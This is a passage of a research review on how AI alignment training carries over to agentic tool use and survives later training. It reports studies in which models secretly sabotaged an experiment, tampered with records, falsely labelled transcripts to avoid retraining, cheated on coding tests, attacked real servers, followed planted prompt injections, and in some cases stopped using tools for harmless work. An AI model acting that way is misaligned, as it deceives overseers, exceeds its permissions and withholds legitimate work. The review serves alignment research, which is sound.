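But the last step of the advice procedure, in which Claude reread each response next to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it to fit better, was not applied to the near-copies. It is fairer to compare the near-copies with advice data that skipped this step, since both then have responses written with added instructions but not rewritten. In that comparison the near-copies did far better, with misbehaviour at 3%, while the advice data left it at 19%, close to where it started. The near-copies probably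 had about ten times as many tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

The experiment shows that good responses to distant prompts can beat mediocre responses to close ones, but not that distant prompts are better in themselves. Rewriting the near-copies in the same way and training on 3 million tokens of each would separate the effect of response quality from that of prompt distance.

The advice prompts also share an important feature with the test, a worthwhile goal that someone could reach by breaking a rule. OpenAI's health-only RL also reduced cheating on some coding tasks without any overlap in topic. The near-copies add the test's setting, but a model can learn to resist a familiar temptation without learning why it should. For the medical developer, a useful demonstration might therefore be a conversation with a trial manager who wants to leave two bad results out of a report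 to the board. The conversation contains no code, but the reasons the model gives would also apply to two failed tests.

### Tools that nobody needed

In another experiment, Anthropic took a version of Claude Sonnet 4's base model that had already had supervised training and trained it with RL on several mixes of harmlessness prompts. The ordinary prompts covered many topics but usually consisted of a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak, with little or no system prompt. The augmented mix kept the same user messages but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

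Performance on the honeypot tests improved faster during RL when the training mix included the augmented prompts, even though the tools were never useful for the request and a human user was always present. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they present the result. The second description is probably safer. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the gain.

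This fits the coverage view well. If no harmlessness prompt includes tools, the rules "decline harmful requests" and "decline harmful requests when there are no tools" fit the training data equally well. Adding irrelevant tool definitions makes the narrower rule fail on some training prompts, much as varying the names of the moves did in Sokoban. The change also takes little extra work, because the developer can reuse the same requests.

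### An attempt that did not carry over

Teaching a model principles does not seem to produce the advice result automatically. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They used about 25 million tokens of documents, then 5,104 demonstrations, then 60 steps of RL in which another model judged whether answers followed the constitution. All the questions about the constitution were self-contained, with no tools or files.

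The training improved the models' behavior in conversation but not when they used tools. In conversation, they cheated less on written tasks that openly described an exploitable grading method, and they gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics. With tools, on real software repair tasks that they could pass only by cheating, they cheated about as often as the original model. On the same family of agentic honeypots that Anthropic used, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often.

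Of the three versions, one gave no reasons for the rules, one said the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from America's interests. These differences had little effect, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that reasons matter. But "America's lead in AI depends on trust" is a thin reason for not harming people, and a model could learn to cite it without learning to work through a dilemma. gpt-oss-20b wrote the answers itself, and Khursheed and colleagues filtered them but did not have a stronger model rewrite them. The questions also included more ordinary requests than hard cases. Any of these factors, or the model's size, could explain the failure.

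### The same request in chat and with tools

Honeypot tests put the model in a situation unlike chat, so they can't show how much of the bad behavior comes from the tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote different versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat, and another gave the model tools for tasks such as placing trades or retrieving patient records. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or filled in a required approval with "skip_approval".

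Their main measure is the probability that the model makes an unsafe call with tools, given that it refused the matching request in chat. They don't report the same probability for requests the model did not refuse in chat, but readers can calculate it from their figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
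| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusing a request in chat did not guarantee that a model would act safely on it with tools. But every model made fewer unsafe calls for the requests it had refused in chat than for the others. Either some of the alignment carried over or the refused requests were more blatantly harmful, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look because it seldom called a tool at all. When it did so for a harmful request, the call was always unsafe.

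The versions with tools also specified which tools to use, so part of the gap may come from the wording. A system prompt with explicit safety rules narrowed the gap in all five models. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen still made unsafe calls for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

Gupta and colleagues looked inside the models and found something similar to what Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages. They measured how strongly a prompt activated the direction that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. Activation was lower when the models had tools in four of the five models, and lower activation predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring activation to its level in chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the models stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The direction seems to affect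 whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. It is also an imperfect measure of refusal, since removing it made two of the models refuse more in chat.

A model can even refuse a request in its final message after it has already made a forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and counted the runs in which this happened. With a system prompt that stressed safety, it still happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. The scoring is strict. In most of the domains, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that looked at a record and then declined to share it would fail. In a real hospital, that might be a privacy breach or a harmless lookup, depending on who had access to the session.

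The most direct test is to train a model on written refusals and then measure its tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot that used 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled the harmless requests in the test. In other combinations, two models stopped calling tools for harmless requests, and another produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each result comes from a single run, but they are enough to show that refusal can carry over from text to tools, and that the training can instead make a model generally reluctant to use tools.

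Developers can also train on tool use directly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several such methods, including AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agentic requests with examples of multi-step tool use for harmless ones. Without the harmless examples, training could produce an agent that is safe only because it does nothing.

### Misbehaviour that chat training leaves behind

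In the cases so far, the model had not learned what to do with tools. The problem is harder when earlier training has already taught it something bad. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless chats. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But misaligned answers were several times more common when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code examples.

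Misaligned answers were still rare, at well under 1%, and came mostly from a couple of questions. Training on insecure code alone produces far higher rates under coding prompts, so most of the repair carried over from chat to code. But a developer who used only the standard questions would have missed the misaligned answers that remained.

The effect is much larger when the good and bad examples are mixed in one training set. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% good chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data changes both how the model behaves in general and how it behaves in contexts like the training data. Good chats counteract the general change, but not necessarily the one tied to code.

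Their results also make the control in which users asked for insecure code for a security class less reassuring. When the researchers trained the newer GPT-4.1 on those examples and put ordinary questions in a classroom setting, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o gave very few misaligned answers.

These are small experiments with deliberately bad data and no RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on reward hacking provides the closest evidence from a realistic pipeline. After their models had learned to cheat in coding environments, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. If the medical model had picked up a habit of faking test results during RL on code, more medical honesty training might likewise remove the dishonesty in chat but leave much of it in agentic tasks. The developer would need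 to test the model with prompts that look like the RL environments, and to know which environments had allowed cheating.

### Agents in 2026

Agents also face dangers that never occur in a plain chat. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant that can read files, send email and run code. The user always asked for something harmless, but an attack was hidden in an instruction file, an email or a web page that the agent encountered while working. The attack success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 40%, and highest against GPT-5.1, at 75%. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or took destructive actions, but it often leaked data.

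Moving the same Sonnet model to a different agent framework raised the overall rate by up to 8.6 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) therefore recommends testing the model, its prompt and the software around it as one system. Longer sessions also seemed to make agents more vulnerable. In eight of the financial cases, attacks on Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time in 10-turn sessions and 77.5% of the time in 64-turn sessions.

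Wei and colleagues present these results as evidence that safety training in chat fails to carry over to agents, but they didn't test matching requests in chat. An agent that follows a planted instruction may have kept all its values but misjudged whom to trust. Readers can learn a lot from the figures about the risk of using such agents, but little about how far chat training carries over.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for newer failures in models from six companies, with 20 runs per model in each of three simulated jobs. The results varied enormously:

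- Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove some of another model's internal representations. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly altered the experiment and let its team believe that everything had gone to plan. Ten of the other eleven models never did this, though most of them sometimes intervened openly.
- A company founder asked the agent to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
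- When an AI company seemed to be misreporting a safety result, no model sent confidential information outside the company in more than three of 20 runs. In an earlier run, however, Claude Opus 4.5 had coached a frightened employee to raise the matter with outsiders.

The researchers also asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would lead to training against such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label 74.4% of the time. When told that the opposite label would lead to that training, it did so 3.3% of the time. The same thing happened at the end of longer sessions with tools. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a complete audit of another model, described that model's refusal accurately, and then gave the false label in all ten runs, but in none when the consequences were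 reversed.

This is close to the question about the failing tests, since the model has the facts and an accurate report would lead to an outcome it tends to avoid. The models that gave false labels were acting on a concern about harm, which their developer presumably wanted them to have, so a gap in safety training doesn't explain the labels very well. That concern carried over to a new job and overrode honesty there. The transcripts all involved causes that Claude models tend to favor, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest. Giving the model a way to decline the task helped, but some Claude models still gave the false label in up to 27% of cases. A developer who trains for several values therefore has to include prompts where those values conflict, in the form the conflict will take in the model's work.

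### What a honeypot test can measure

Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote scenarios, ran them against particular models, and revised them until they found a notable failure. A high failure rate shows that the failure is possible and recurs in that scenario, but a model with a low rate might have failed more often in a version nobody looked for. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaves could still have a true failure rate of about 16%, by the method the researchers use for their error bars.

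Models may also notice that they are being tested. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so its perfect score apparently depended partly on recognising the test. But a model that suspects a test does not always behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be under test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It secretly altered the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight.

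Models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. Khursheed and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. In another incident that year, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. Neither failure happened in a scenario written to tempt a model, so contrived tests alone don't explain the problem.

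Training on near-copies of a honeypot makes its score even less informative, because a low rate of misbehavior no longer shows how the model behaves in situations the developer didn't anticipate. The medical developer should therefore keep the code reports out of training. Even then, the developer would need about 300 independent runs with no false reports to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the reports are false, and the result would hold only for the kinds of repository, instructions and tools in those runs.

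## Whether alignment survives later training on other prompts

Suppose the medical model has passed its honesty tests, and the developer then trains it on coding tasks for several weeks. This training neither rewards nor penalises honesty about drugs, but it changes the weights the model uses for both subjects.

There were good reasons to expect the effects of alignment training to fade during later training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse requests or admit ignorance. It also cites more recent work in which RL on mathematics and code, with a KL penalty, preserved safety better. The effects of document training lasted through Anthropic's harmlessness RL but mostly faded during OpenAI's capabilities training.

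### Where a model's stances come from

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' values by testing saved copies of each model during SFT and preference training. They measured values by the stances a model took on questions that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration. From 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, they selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's value on a topic was the average of these estimates over the topic's questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and found 92% agreement.

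Views on immigration are easy to measure, and few developers train for them on purpose, so they show how a training stage affects a value that nobody was targeting. They are, however, a different kind of thing from honesty.

The team first applied SFT to four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either WildChat's real conversations or Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 model-written instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only one point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

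The datasets explain the difference. Of the WildChat conversations that touched on the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, often because GPT-3.5, which wrote the responses, had declined to answer. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Both datasets are meant for training models to follow instructions, but the models also learned political stances from them as a side effect.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). The stances mostly stayed where SFT had left them. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points with UltraFeedback, but support for climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

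Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The team applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which went through every training stage. The two sets scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating at an optimisation task and 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families. The post also doesn't describe what the later stages trained on, so one stage could have done some damage that another repaired, despite the similar final scores.

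### The value gap

According to *Value Drifts*, tens of thousands of human and AI preferences changed so little because the two responses in a standard preference pair usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. The researchers call the difference in stance between the preferred and rejected responses the value gap.

One of their prompts asks what we can do to fight climate change. A response that recommends action by individuals, communities and governments supports climate action. A response that warns of job losses and higher living costs, and recommends promoting growth instead, opposes it. If the judge is certain about both, it assigns them probabilities of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for support, neutral and oppose. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, the widest gap possible. Now suppose the rejected response recommends the same measures as the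 first one, but in a rambling paragraph. Both responses are then (1, 0, 0), and the gap is zero. Training on this pair can teach the model to write more clearly, but not which side to take.

To test the explanation, the team took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two preference datasets and had another model write a supporting and an opposing response to each. They trained one copy of a model with the supporting responses marked as preferred, and another with the labels swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance rose in the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

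| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +15 | +53 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +2 | +46 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +43 | +84 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | 0 | +90 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +24 | +44 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +4 | +2 | +57 |

The DPO column is the most informative. The two copies trained on the same prompts and responses but moved in opposite directions because the labels differed. So knowing the prompts in a later stage isn't enough to predict how that stage will change a value. A developer also needs to know which differences between responses the stage rewards. The contrast with the standard datasets is harder to interpret, because selecting prompts on these topics also made such prompts far more common in training, which may account for part of the larger shifts.

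The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. They think SimPO changes the model little once the preferred response is ahead by a set margin. However, they ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, which could by itself explain much of the gap. PPO also learns only from responses the model writes, and a model that is nearly always neutral on abortion writes few opinionated answers to reinforce, whereas DPO's training data already contains them. The paper's appendix lists much larger PPO shifts for models that started from Alpaca, but the figures for a Llama and a Qwen model are identical, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

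### Helpfulness training in agents

Agents can also retain most of what they learned in earlier training after later training on a different objective. Plaut (2026) tested agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After DPO on safety, the same model asked the user for the dose.

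Plaut had planned to start from safe models and watch helpfulness training erode their safety. But every open model in the study tended to act first and check later, so the safety had to be trained in first. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters then went through safety training (S), helpfulness training (H), or both in turn. The measure of persistence is

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},$$

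which is 0 if the second stage wipes out the first and 1 if it leaves the safety score untouched. With invented scores of 1.4 out of 3 after helpfulness training alone and 2.4 after safety training alone, a persistence of 84% would mean a final score of 2.24.

The actual average was 84% at both DPO settings tested. In the reverse order, only 11% and 4% of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training, so the effects of whichever training comes first don't always last. The models trained on safety and then helpfulness also remained less helpful than those trained on helpfulness alone. Models didn't learn the best strategy in the data, which was to look things up and then act safely, under any order of training.

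This was a mild test of persistence, because the second stage changed the objective but reused the same 72 training tasks. Helpfulness also had almost no correlation with safety in the preference data ($R^2 = 0.01$), so training for helpfulness did little to reward recklessness systematically. Plaut adds that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, and that testing one algorithm on one benchmark can't settle the question.

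### Refusals that look intact

Later training can also weaken alignment in ways that don't show in ordinary use. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless factual questions with a search tool, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Afterwards the models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before. Under mild pressure, however, they complied more easily than the original models, and the safety score of their search queries was up to almost 70% lower.

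The likely reason is that RL displaced a habit the models had learned in instruction tuning, which was to turn a harmful request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of a crime. RL rewarded searches that closely match what the user asked, because these find the answer. The two habits never conflict on harmless questions, so the training gave no sign that one was displacing the other. A developer who reran only the refusal tests would have concluded that nothing had changed.

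Yang and colleagues prevented the damage by changing the reward. They found a direction in the models' activations that tracks how harmful a search is, and subtracted a penalty when a query moved along it. Training with this penalty on only harmless questions restored the original level of safety within 200 steps, without reducing accuracy.

### When breaking a rule earns more

The search training never rewarded the model for doing harm, but Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward. In one, an agent has computing jobs to finish and can send some to an outside service, although its instructions cap the number of requests. The agent can meet the basic goal without exceeding the cap, but extra requests get more work done, and the software doesn't block them. The reward accurately measures the work done and doesn't depend on whether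 the agent obeys the cap.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on such tasks with GRPO, once rewarding only the work and once also penalizing any rule violation at any point. The table shows results on new tasks of the same kind. A "profitable violation" is one that earned more than any permitted strategy could.

| | Before RL | Work only | Work with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
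| Finished with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done when the rules allowed more requests (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The last row shows why a developer might miss the problem. The model trained only for work did get better at the job, so a test that measured only output would have shown progress.

Including profitable shortcuts in fewer training tasks slowed the rise in violations but did not stop it. When a quarter of the tasks had a shortcut, the violation rate was 18.8%, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training when all of them did. With further training on the mixture in which a quarter had a shortcut, the rate reached 97.9%.

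The penalty works by making shortcuts earn less than the best permitted strategy. If that strategy earns 0.7 and the best shortcut earns 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. Shen used a penalty of 1. The effect carried over to release workflows, where approval and evidence requirements changed during the job. The penalised model finished within the rules 89.1% of the time, against 53.1% for the model trained on work alone. Adding the penalty after a model had learned the shortcuts only partly removed them. The method depends on a program that can detect every violation, which is available for these artificial tasks but not for many real ones.

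### Rewarding a trained character for misbehaving

Khursheed and colleagues used character training to teach three versions of gpt-oss-20b the same five rules. They gave two versions different reasons for the rules and gave the third none. They then applied "opposing RL", which rewards breaking the rules. One kind rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalising answers to the plain requests. The other used coding environments that rewarded cheating. They tested the first kind on all three versions and the second kind only on the two that had been given reasons.

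None of the characters survived the later training. Without character training, the rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up with the untrained model by step 120. Rewarding models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, to 65% at step 120. The rise was slowed about as much in a model whose character training had left out the rule against harm, so the delay didn't come from that rule. The character-trained models also learned to cheat in the coding environments. The reason a model had learned for its rules made little difference, though each constitution had only one character-training run.

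The character-trained models still remembered their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, for instance because the item was "just a small weapon". The untrained model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. Monitors can look for such arguments. But after the coding RL, monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating on one set of tasks, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

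More of the alignment training's effect survived in behaviour that the later RL did not reward. On written tasks with an exploitable grading method, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b, even after RL that rewarded them for cheating on code. After the RL on harmful requests, lying on a separate honesty benchmark rose for gpt-oss-20b but hardly rose for the character-trained models. This roughly fits the coverage view, although harmful actions in the agentic honeypots became more common in every model after the RL on harmful requests.

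The constitution included two harmless preferences. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted through RL, but the preference for America often eroded, even when the RL didn't reward the opposite. Nobody has explained why one faded and the other didn't.

The opposing RL was deliberately artificial. Half of the prompts in the harmful-request runs used the mathematical disguise, and every coding environment in the other runs was open to cheating. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found alignment more durable because the later RL in those studies didn't reward the opposite behaviour. One of the studies they cite found that the effects of training against scheming degraded only slightly under further capabilities RL.

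### Resistance to bad instructions and bad advice

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two persistence tests on their beneficial-trait models, with more hopeful results. In the first, which used prompts, instructions to act as a bad medical adviser hurt the trained model about half as much as the baseline. Another prompt, meant to draw out forbidden answers about mental health, lowered the trained model's average score by 0.032, compared with 0.211 for the baseline.

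The second test is more relevant to later training. The team fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, then measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before any RL | Model after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's values | −0.46 | −0.07 |
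| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice. Outside medicine, the model with earlier alignment training lost 0.26 points less on average than the other model, compared with only 0.07 points less on the health tests. Here too, later training overrode the earlier training on the prompts it used but weakened it much less on others.

The comparison has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. The other model had no RL at all, so a long run of any RL might have made the model's good behaviour just as hard to remove. Their other experiments included a baseline that got the same amount of standard RL, and fine-tuning it on the same bad advice would settle this. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and want tests with longer fine-tuning and other model families. They also point out that a method for entrenching a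 good character could entrench a bad one.

### What decides whether the lesson lasts

A simple model of RL helps to connect these results. Suppose that a share $f$ of the later prompts gives the model a choice between an honest report and a false one, that the model currently writes the false one with probability $p$, and that the false one earns $g$ more reward. In the plainest form of RL, each step changes the log-odds of a false report by an amount proportional to

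$$f \, g \, p(1-p).$$

If $g$ is zero, this term vanishes and the lesson does not change, as when both responses in a preference pair take the same stance. If $g$ is positive, false reports become more common, and a small $f$ or $p$ only delays this, just as rare conflicts delayed the shortcuts in Shen's experiment. If the penalty is larger than the gain, $g$ is negative and the same training reinforces honesty. The formula leaves out spillover from other prompts through the shared weights, which seems to have occurred in the search agents.

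Earlier alignment training helps through the factor $p$. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, argue that RL on a model's own responses preserves a safety buffer because it can only reinforce what the model already writes. Their runs used 600 prompts with five responses each, or 3,000 responses. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 responses would probably not misbehave in any of them, so RL would have no misbehavior to reinforce. At the 8% rate that gpt-oss-20b started from on the disguised requests, there would be about 240 examples. The buffer disappears when the training responses are not the model's own, as in SFT or in DPO on another model's answers. How much harm emerged in their runs also depended heavily on the environment.

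A developer can also keep training on some of the old data. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested this with simple simulated learners. Their learned restraint collapsed within five encounters per situation once only task completion earned reward. With full replay of the earlier data, violations stayed at or below 0.01%. But when Khursheed and colleagues filled about a quarter of each coding step with questions about the constitution, cheating did not fall. The questions were single-turn conversations, so they did not change the reward for cheating on code.

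The medical developer should first find out the sign of $g$ in the coding stage. If a verifier only runs the code, $g$ is zero, so training neither rewards nor penalizes honesty. If a reward model is used, the developer can find the sign by scoring the paired reports suggested earlier. If false reports score higher, the developer should add a penalty, which is easy to compute from the test log, before training starts, because preventing a shortcut is easier than removing it once the model has learned it.

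## Whether larger base models carry alignment further

The medical developer could also start from a larger base model, which might help in three ways. A larger reward model might judge code reports better even if it was trained on medical comparisons. A larger policy might apply what it learned from the medical prompts to more kinds of prompt. It might also be more likely to learn honesty rather than a substitute such as hedging. A model that learns the wrong behavior and applies it widely could be worse than one whose training has no effect outside medicine.

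To compare studies, it helps to turn their results into slopes. If a model with $n_1$ parameters (the numbers a network learns) scores $s_1$, and one with $n_2$ parameters scores $s_2$, the change per tenfold increase in size is

$$\frac{s_2 - s_1}{\log_{10}(n_2/n_1)}.$$

Most of the slopes below rest on only two or three sizes, so they are rough.

### Reward models trained on forum votes

The largest experiment on reward models is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the better one. Then they tested the models on benchmarks from elsewhere. The effect of size depended on what the test measured:

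- **Deceptive answers.** Some answers were well written but off-topic or incomplete, or contained planted errors. Models of every size got better at spotting these with more data, and larger models did better.
- **Answers that are right or wrong.** On six tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions, the 1.5B model improved on none. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72B model improved on all six.
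- **Matters of taste.** More data didn't help any of the models to predict which answers people or GPT-4 preferred, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

Style partly explains the last result. Larger models relied less on an answer's length, while some of the human and AI judges favoured long answers. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on two of the three tests of taste.

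Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on three standard preference datasets, with and without the forum training. This gives six matched pairs, in which the larger model is about ten times the size of the smaller one. The table shows averages over the six pairs, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | 7B | 72B | Change per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 66.8% | 75.2% | +8.4 |
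| Good-looking but wrong answers | 83.2% | 87.3% | +4.1 |
| Human preferences in chat | 64.7% | 66.8% | +2.0 |
| Answering requests that only sound harmful | 94.5% | 97.5% | +3.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.1% | 98.3% | −0.8 |
| Picking the more harmless response | 69.0% | 66.4% | −2.6 |

In the last row, the larger model did worse in all six pairs, which is a reason to doubt that size helps with values in general. The larger model may have learned more thoroughly to prefer helpful answers, which the preference data mostly reward. Size helped most on problems limited by knowledge. Catching a false report about tests is partly such a problem, because the reward model has to understand the log.

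### A giant judge and a small specialist

A reward model also has to change its ranking of responses when the prompt asks for something different. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this on 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four acceptable responses that varied in stylistic features such as formality, length and technicality. The models then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Two paraphrases of every prompt test whether the ranking stays the same when only the wording changes.

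Every response is correct for some prompt, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

| Model | How it judges | Pairs right | Best of four | Same ranking after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | trained reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235B | prompted to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
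| Qwen2.5, 7B | prompted to rank all four | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |
| Qwen3, 235B | prompted to score each | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | prompted to score each | 43.77% | 20.02% | above 44% |

With the method held fixed, accuracy on pairs rises by about 8 points per tenfold increase in size when the model ranks all four responses, and by about 9 when it scores each. The two Qwen models are also a generation apart, which may account for some of this gain. The near-tie at the top doesn't show that size is useless, since one model was trained to score responses and the other was only prompted to. It does show that training for the task can make up for a nearly thirtyfold difference in size. Larger size did little to make judgments more stable. The 235B model reordered the responses after most paraphrases, and when it scored them one at a time it was less consistent than the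 7B model.

*RMGAP* measures how sensitive a reward model is to style rather than to the facts the developer cares about. A reward model could learn that teenagers want a casual answer and still miss two failed tests in a log.

Other comparisons of reward models also give mixed results on size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. Versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% on three benchmarks, a gain of about 11 points per tenfold increase in size. But on the same benchmarks, a conventional 7B reward model from the InternLM2 family slightly beat the 20B one, and Skywork's 8B model beat its 27B model by 3.7 points. That 27B model won the discrepancy competition run by Luo and colleagues, so the order of two models can depend on the test. For video generation, *SoliReward* (2025)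 reports that going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 5 points, and that going to 14 billion added little more.

Larger judges also seem to train better policies, but a judge's score on an accuracy benchmark doesn't show how much better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies that write stories, and had a fixed 32B judge rate the results. Judges that reasoned before choosing the better story were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, judges that named the better story without reasoning trained better policies. Among these simpler judges, larger ones trained a better 4B policy even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

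### What more prompts add

The developer could spend the money on more preference data instead. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of prompts ranged from 2 to 1,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons and served as the ground truth.

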